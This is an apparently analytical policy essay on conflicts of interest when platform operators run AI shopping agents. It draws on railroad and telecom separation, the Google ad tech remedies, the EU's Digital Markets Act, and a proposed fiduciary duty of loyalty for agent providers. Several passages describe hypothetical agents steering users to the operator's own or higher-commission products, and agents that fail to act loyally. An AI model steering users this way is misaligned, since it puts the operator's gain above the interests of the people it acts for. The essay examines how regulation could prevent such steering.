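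A behavioural rule forbids favouritism but doesn't remove the $10 gain from steering a sale. To make steering unprofitable, the penalty per sale caught must exceed $1,000 if investigators catch one steered sale in 100, or $100 if they catch one in ten.

A duty of loyalty also governs conduct, but it protects an agent's user rather than a rival seller. If a shopping agent picked its company's own headphones against the shopper's interests, the company would be accountable to the shopper.

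| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | The owner's gain from favouring its own business | Differences in commissions and advertising fees, and any bias in the model |
| Functional separation | The staff's reasons and means to favour the affiliate | The owner's gain |
| Behavioural rule | The practices it names, if somebody enforces it | The motive, and practices it does not name |
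| Duty of loyalty | The provider's freedom to put itself before the user | Harm to outsiders that costs the user nothing |

### Railroads, coal and telephone lines

Structural separation is much older than software. In the early twentieth century, a few American railroads owned most of Pennsylvania's anthracite mines and also carried coal for independent mines. Suppose a railroad charged $2 to carry a ton that cost it $1 to move. An independent mine paid $2. The railroad's own mine also paid $2 on paper, but the company as a whole spent only $1, so it could raise the freight rate to cut its rivals' profits at little cost to itself.

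In 1906, Congress passed the commodities clause, which from 1908 forbade railroads to carry across state lines any goods they had produced or owned, except timber and their own supplies. The Supreme Court weakened the clause in 1909 by ruling that a railroad that merely owned shares in a coal company had no "interest" in the company's coal. Railroads could therefore comply by putting their mines into companies they still owned.

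The Court later became stricter. In 1915 it struck down a contract under which the Lackawanna railroad sold its coal at the mine to a company set up for the railroad's own shareholders. In 1920 it ordered the break-up of the Reading holding company, which controlled both a railroad and a coal company. But in 1936 it let a railroad that belonged to U.S. Steel keep carrying the steelmaker's goods. The clause did separate some railroads from their mines after long litigation, but its weak point was the definition of ownership. A similar law for AI marketplaces would have to specify whether a revenue-sharing contract, or an exclusive deal to supply the model, counts as an interest in a seller.

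Britain tried functional separation with BT, which owned the national telephone network and also competed with companies that rented its lines. From 2006, BT ran the network through a division called Openreach, which had its own managers and bonuses and had to serve BT's rivals on the same terms as the rest of BT. Rivals' use of the lines grew quickly. But the regulator, Ofcom, concluded in 2016 that BT still had the incentive and the ability to favour itself in decisions about the network's future. In 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company, though BT still owns it.

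The Openreach case suggests that functional separation can deal with everyday transactions better than with strategic decisions. An AI company could stop its retail staff from reading rivals' bids, but its board could still decide to develop only the features that help the company's own shop.

### What the US government wanted from Google

In its pretrial brief in the case over Google's advertising business, the Justice Department called Google's common control of DFP, AdX and Google Ads the "root of the evil". It wanted structural remedies to change the ownership of these products, as well as behavioural remedies to change Google's conduct.

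PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* lists three structural requests:

- Google would sell AdX, its exchange, within twelve months.
- Within the same period, it would publish the code with which DFP, its ad server, makes the final choice among offers. A neutral body such as Prebid.org, the group behind the main open-source software for header bidding, would then administer that code.
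- If competition had not returned after three years, Google would sell the rest of DFP.

The government also asked for a trustee with full access to Google's source code, a fund to help publishers switch to other tools, and conduct rules lasting ten years by PPC Land's account. (Other coverage says fifteen.)

Selling AdX would have protected publishers from DFP. It would also have removed Google's main reason to favour AdX in its buying tools, because Google would no longer have earned an exchange fee when those tools sent bids there. Publishing the code would not have changed that motive, but it would have made a last look in the final auction harder to hide.

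### What Judge Brinkema ordered

On 2 September 2026 Brinkema turned down all three structural requests and accepted most of the conduct rules, with changes, as Rijo reported in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). The Department of Justice (2026) describes the main requirements:

- Google must connect both AdX and DFP to Prebid's software.
- AdX must send live bids to rival ad servers.
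- Google must share data with publishers and competitors.
- Google may not favour its own tools when it bids.

Google agreed during the case to explain how its auctions work and to stop Google Ads from bidding in discriminatory ways. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance. EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* (2026) reports that the rules will apply worldwide for six years, and that the court can extend them if Google has not complied.

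The connections to rivals are meant to weaken the tie between Google's products. Under the order, a publisher could use a rival's ad server, use Prebid to request bids from AdX and other exchanges, and let the rival's software choose the winner. Google would still own AdX but could no longer use its bids to keep the publisher on DFP.

The rule on buying tools is harder to police. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains that Google Ads may not route bids to Google's own exchange and ad server unless advertisers instruct it to in order to meet their goals for return on investment. Many advertisers just set a target and let Google's software decide how to meet it. If such a target counts as an instruction, the monitor will have to work out whether AdX gave the advertiser a better return than another exchange would have.

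The order also leaves out DV360, the buying tool behind Project Poirot. The court had found monopolies only in ad servers and exchanges, which helps explain the omission. But Google keeps AdX, so it still has a reason to send DV360's bids there. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the proposed judgment also excludes mobile apps, video streams, social media and connected television.

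Brinkema gave the two sides 30 days to draft a final judgment together. They filed 41 pages on 2 October, showing both wordings where they disagreed. The government wants AdX open to rivals within six months and Google wants twelve. Under Google's version, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months, a third of the order's term, or longer if local law required it. The two sides also disagree about the monitor's powers and about access to data, and Google considers the government's section on enforcement unnecessary.

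Brinkema had not signed the draft by 6 October, Rijo reports, and on 20 October EconoTimes still described the judgment as not yet entered. Most of its terms take effect 60 days after she signs it. Google said in *Our remedies proposal in the DOJ ad tech case* (2025) that it would appeal against the finding that its publisher tools broke the law. The Justice Department has not ruled out appealing against the refusal to break Google up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

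### Her reasons, and the replies

Brinkema called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

Brinkema's doubts about whether a sale was realistic began with the buyer. Google's lawyer Karen Dunn had argued that moving customers would take years and that there was no evidence a buyer existed, according to The Current's *Google avoids ad tech breakup*. According to Digiday, Brinkema observed during the trial that an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review. Google would almost certainly have had a sale put on hold during its appeals, and the market would have kept changing in the meantime.

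Montoya replies that interested companies did testify, but could not promise to buy AdX before examining it, which is normal in any acquisition. Closing AdX was also an option and would not have required a buyer, though it might have disrupted publishers more than a sale. According to slides from the government's closing argument in the Google case, Brinkema asked Tim Craycroft, a Google executive, what would happen if AdX disappeared. She suggested that publishers might get about the same benefit from Prebid if Google Ads could bid through it. Craycroft agreed that connecting Google's advertisers to Prebid would be natural.

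Brinkema held that data sharing and connections to rivals could achieve what a sale would, and that courts do not usually order a sale to undo an unlawful tie. In its post-trial brief, Google cites the government's lead economist, who conceded to her that a sale would be unnecessary if conduct rules were well crafted and enforced. Both conditions are hard to meet in a market where publishers could not see most of Google's past favouritism.

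The government had also argued that Google would find ways round any rules. Its lawyer Matthew Huppert predicted that Google would "test boundaries every step of the way". Google had repeatedly replaced one advantage for AdX with another, which gives his prediction some support. According to Montoya, Brinkema gave this history little weight because she did not think courts order structural remedies to ensure that a monopolist has no incentive to offend again.

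Courts also have trouble banning practices that nobody has invented yet. An American injunction must specify what a company may not do. In the separate case about Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta refused in 2025 to forbid Google to circumvent his order, because he found the proposed wording too vague. A ban that is precise enough for a court may therefore be so narrow that a company can evade it. Ordering a sale avoids this problem because the court doesn't have to predict the next practice.

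Brinkema also thought AI might "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web, and counted this against a sale. A changing market makes AdX harder to value, but it also makes six years of detailed rules harder to write, because the rules refer to today's products and connections.

Critics' main objection is that the conflict remains. Tech Policy Press' *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You Too* notes that Google will still own both the ad server and the exchange. Montoya regrets that Brinkema rejected most of the protections against retaliation. Those protections could matter to a publisher considering whether to report a breach by a company it depends on. Montoya still calls the conduct rules a good first step, and the chief executive of PubMatic, a rival exchange, expects them to open the market on both sides for the first time in about 15 years.

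With this ruling, American antitrust agencies have now failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Amazon's trial is still to come.

### France and the European Commission

France had already tried conduct rules on the same business. In June 2021 its competition authority fined Google €220 million and accepted Google's binding three-year promises to make its ad server and exchange work better with rivals' tools and to end terms that favoured its own. In the United States, opponents of a purely behavioural remedy cited testimony that the French rules had no effect. Montoya writes that the plaintiffs also had evidence of Google violating remedies abroad, and that Brinkema downplayed it.

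If the French rules changed nothing, Google may have broken its promises, the promises may have been too weak, or rivals may have gained little from changes in one country when the same exchange served publishers everywhere. The American order applies worldwide, but that addresses only the third problem. Its monitor may help with the first if the final judgment gives the monitor enough power.

When the European Commission fined Google in September 2025, it said that selling part of Google's services appeared to be the only way to end the conflict of interest. Constantin (2026) contrasts this position with Brinkema's in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*. In November 2025, Google proposed changing how its tools work without selling any of them. The Commission gave itself more time in March 2026 and was still assessing the plan in early September, according to The Next Web's *Brussels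 said only a breakup would fix Google’s ad tech*.

A European sale now looks less likely. Google runs its buying tools, selling tools and exchange as one global system, so the Commission would have to carve out a European part or force a sale that also affected American customers. Anthony Whelan, the head of the Commission's competition department, has called such structural remedies "very difficult". President Trump has also threatened tariffs over European action against American technology companies.

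Some companies that brought the complaint privately told Politico they no longer expect a sale. Tim Cowen, a lawyer for one complainant, said the critical issue was non-discrimination. Arielle Garcia of the campaign group Check My Ads disagrees, arguing that a company with the incentive and the means will always find another way to get the same result. Her argument is stronger in theory, but an order Brussels could not enforce would protect nobody, and Google would keep its current system during years of appeals.

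### Does the Digital Markets Act reach an AI agent?

The Commission can also act under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which forbids a "gatekeeper" from ranking its own products and services above similar ones from other companies, and requires it to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms.

The ban applies only to companies that the Commission has designated, and only to the services it has listed for each. A company normally qualifies if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The listed services include Amazon's store and Google Search.

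The DMA defines ranking broadly enough to apply to some AI agents. The definition covers the prominence that a marketplace or virtual assistant gives to an offer, whatever technology it uses, even if the customer sees only one result. If Alexa for Shopping recommends a single kettle from Amazon's store, the recommendation probably counts as a ranking. Amazon's compliance report already covered its assistant's recommendations.

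Automatic purchases are harder to classify because the definition of ranking refers to how a company presents, organises or communicates offers. An agent might compare 50 kettles internally and buy one without showing the user any of them. The Commission could argue that choosing one offer from 50 is a ranking with a single result, and Amazon could answer that carrying out an order is a different service.

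Other kinds of favouritism are more clearly outside the ban on favouring one's own products. The ban would not apply to a start-up whose agent promoted the start-up's own shop, because the start-up would not be a gatekeeper. It also does not directly cover an agent that prefers one independent seller because that seller pays a higher commission, although the requirement for fair terms might.

Under the DMA, if the Commission issues at least three decisions against a gatekeeper within eight years, it can open an investigation that may lead to an order to sell part of the business. This resembles the delayed sale of DFP that Brinkema refused to order. The prospect of a forced sale gives a company a stronger reason to obey conduct rules than a fine as small as Google's in July 2026.

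### A duty of loyalty

The DMA compares how different sellers are treated. In August 2026, Genasci Smith and colleagues at Stanford proposed focusing on the user instead, by having Congress treat companies that develop and deploy AI agents as fiduciaries. Fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, are legally required to put someone else's interests before their own.

The duty would fall on the companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. Existing agency law would probably not impose it automatically, since that law expects the principal to control the agent directly, and a shopper does not control the company behind a shopping agent. The proposal has four obligations:

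1. **Disclosure.** The company must reveal commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
2. **No harmful steering.** The agent must not direct users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests. The Stanford example is a travel agent that books a dearer affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews.
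3. **Limits on data.** The company may use what it learns through the agent only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. **Consent to serious actions.** In areas such as finance, the agent must ask before it takes certain high-stakes actions.

The limit on data could be the easiest to enforce, because an investigator would need to show that the retail business used the data, but not how much any customer lost. A lawyer who uses a client's secrets to trade shares breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing, and Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the same principle to a shopping agent whose operator gathers competitive intelligence. The consent requirement does less to prevent steering, because a user who approves a purchase may see only the option the agent selected.

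The duty would apply only to tasks that an agent performs with authority delegated by a user. Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with health care and finance, where companies already have similar duties, so the duty might not cover ordinary shopping agents at first.

In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act, which has a similar aim. It would create a register of agent providers at the Federal Trade Commission and ban agents from conduct that benefits the agent's side "to the detriment of the user". It would also have the government's standards institute, NIST, develop ways to verify an agent's identity and to limit or withdraw its permissions. The draft would not require registered providers to adopt these standards, and Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to close that gap. The bill was still a discussion draft in August, and its prospects in the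 Senate were uncertain.

A duty of loyalty to the user would not replace a ban on self-preferencing. Suppose Amazon and an outside seller offer equally good kettles at $40 each, and Amazon's agent always picks Amazon's. The shopper loses nothing, so the agent has probably been loyal, but the outside seller loses every sale. Now suppose an outside seller pays Amazon a high commission, and the agent recommends that seller's $45 kettle over an identical one at $40. The shopper loses $5 and has grounds to call the agent disloyal, even though Amazon did not favour its own product.

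### Objections to the duty

Commissions can fund agents that are free to use. An agent that makes 20 purchases a year for someone, at an average commission of $2, earns $40 a year. If a duty of loyalty ended those commissions, the provider might charge the user $40 a year instead, and people who shop little might stop using the agent. But the Stanford proposal allows commissions if they are disclosed. A provider could keep the income and remove most of the temptation to favor products that pay it more by charging every seller the same fixed fee per sale. A uniform percentage would work less well because it pays more on more expensive products.

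Owens and Law (2026) say in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that a loyal agent would find the cheapest flight that meets the traveller's criteria. This standard is vague because travellers seldom state all their criteria, and some would gladly pay $30 more to avoid a night in an airport. A court could ask whether the agent would have chosen the same flight if the airlines had swapped commissions, without having to decide which flight was best. Investigators can test this by running the agent again with the commissions swapped.

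It is also unclear how the law should treat a company that tries to make its agent loyal but fails, as can happen when the only safeguard is an instruction to put the customer first. Owens and Law argue that if a company cannot make its agent act in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy it. That seems right for an agent that manages a pension. For everyday shopping, a duty to test for bias and correct it would be easier to meet, and a company that ignored its own test results would still be in breach.

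**Undetected breaches.** A user whose agent steers them into paying $8 too much will rarely notice and would not sue over $8, but across ten million purchases the same steering costs users $80 million. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough, and propose that companies report serious incidents to the FTC, including costly bookings with partners. But a company will not report a bias that it has not looked for or would rather hide. Enforcing a duty of loyalty therefore requires a regulator that can test agents and inspect their records.

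The FTC can already prohibit unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines call for disclosing connections that affect the credibility of an endorsement. Its earlier AI cases mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about an AI lawyer. It is uncertain whether the FTC would treat an agent's self-preferencing as unfair.

**Agents that openly serve sellers.** A shop assistant may recommend the shop's own brand, and most customers expect it. Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who use Sparky, its AI assistant, spend about 35% more than other shoppers. Owens and Law treat this as a warning about steering, but people planning a large purchase may be more likely to use the assistant. A law that forced every seller's chatbot to work for the buyer would ban an ordinary form of selling.

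The Stanford proposal partly avoids this problem by applying only to delegated tasks. Sparky could suggest Walmart's ribs for a barbecue, but it would have to put the customer first once the customer asked it to choose and buy the food. Alexa for Shopping does both jobs in the same conversation, so customers may not notice when it stops selling and starts acting for them. The experiment with sponsored books suggests that a label might not help much.

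### Treating the operator's agent as an ordinary participant

Rules for AI agents can also miss the conflict of interest because of how they classify the companies involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, misses it because it treats a platform's own agents as ordinary participants. The paper does not commit the government to any policy.

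The framework sorts systems by who governs them. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. A marketplace fits the second category, where the framework assumes each organisation has given up unilateral control.

The classification works for many risks. An operator's shopping agent can misread an instruction or fall for a malicious message just as an outsider's can, and the same safeguards help both. The framework is also meant to map risks rather than recommend policy, which is a reason to leave out competition problems.

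The assumption about control fails when the operator joins its own market, because the operator can still change the rules without anyone else's agreement. If a reviewer had treated Google's buying tools as ordinary participants, they might have checked the tools' identity, permissions and bids. That review would have missed First Look and Last Look, because Google built them into the ad server that ran the contest.

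For each risk, the framework identifies who is in a position to act. In a marketplace where the operator also trades, a control against self-preferencing cannot depend on the operator alone. The framework could record the operator's two roles separately, assign that control to an outside auditor or a regulator, and keep its other safeguards the same for every agent.
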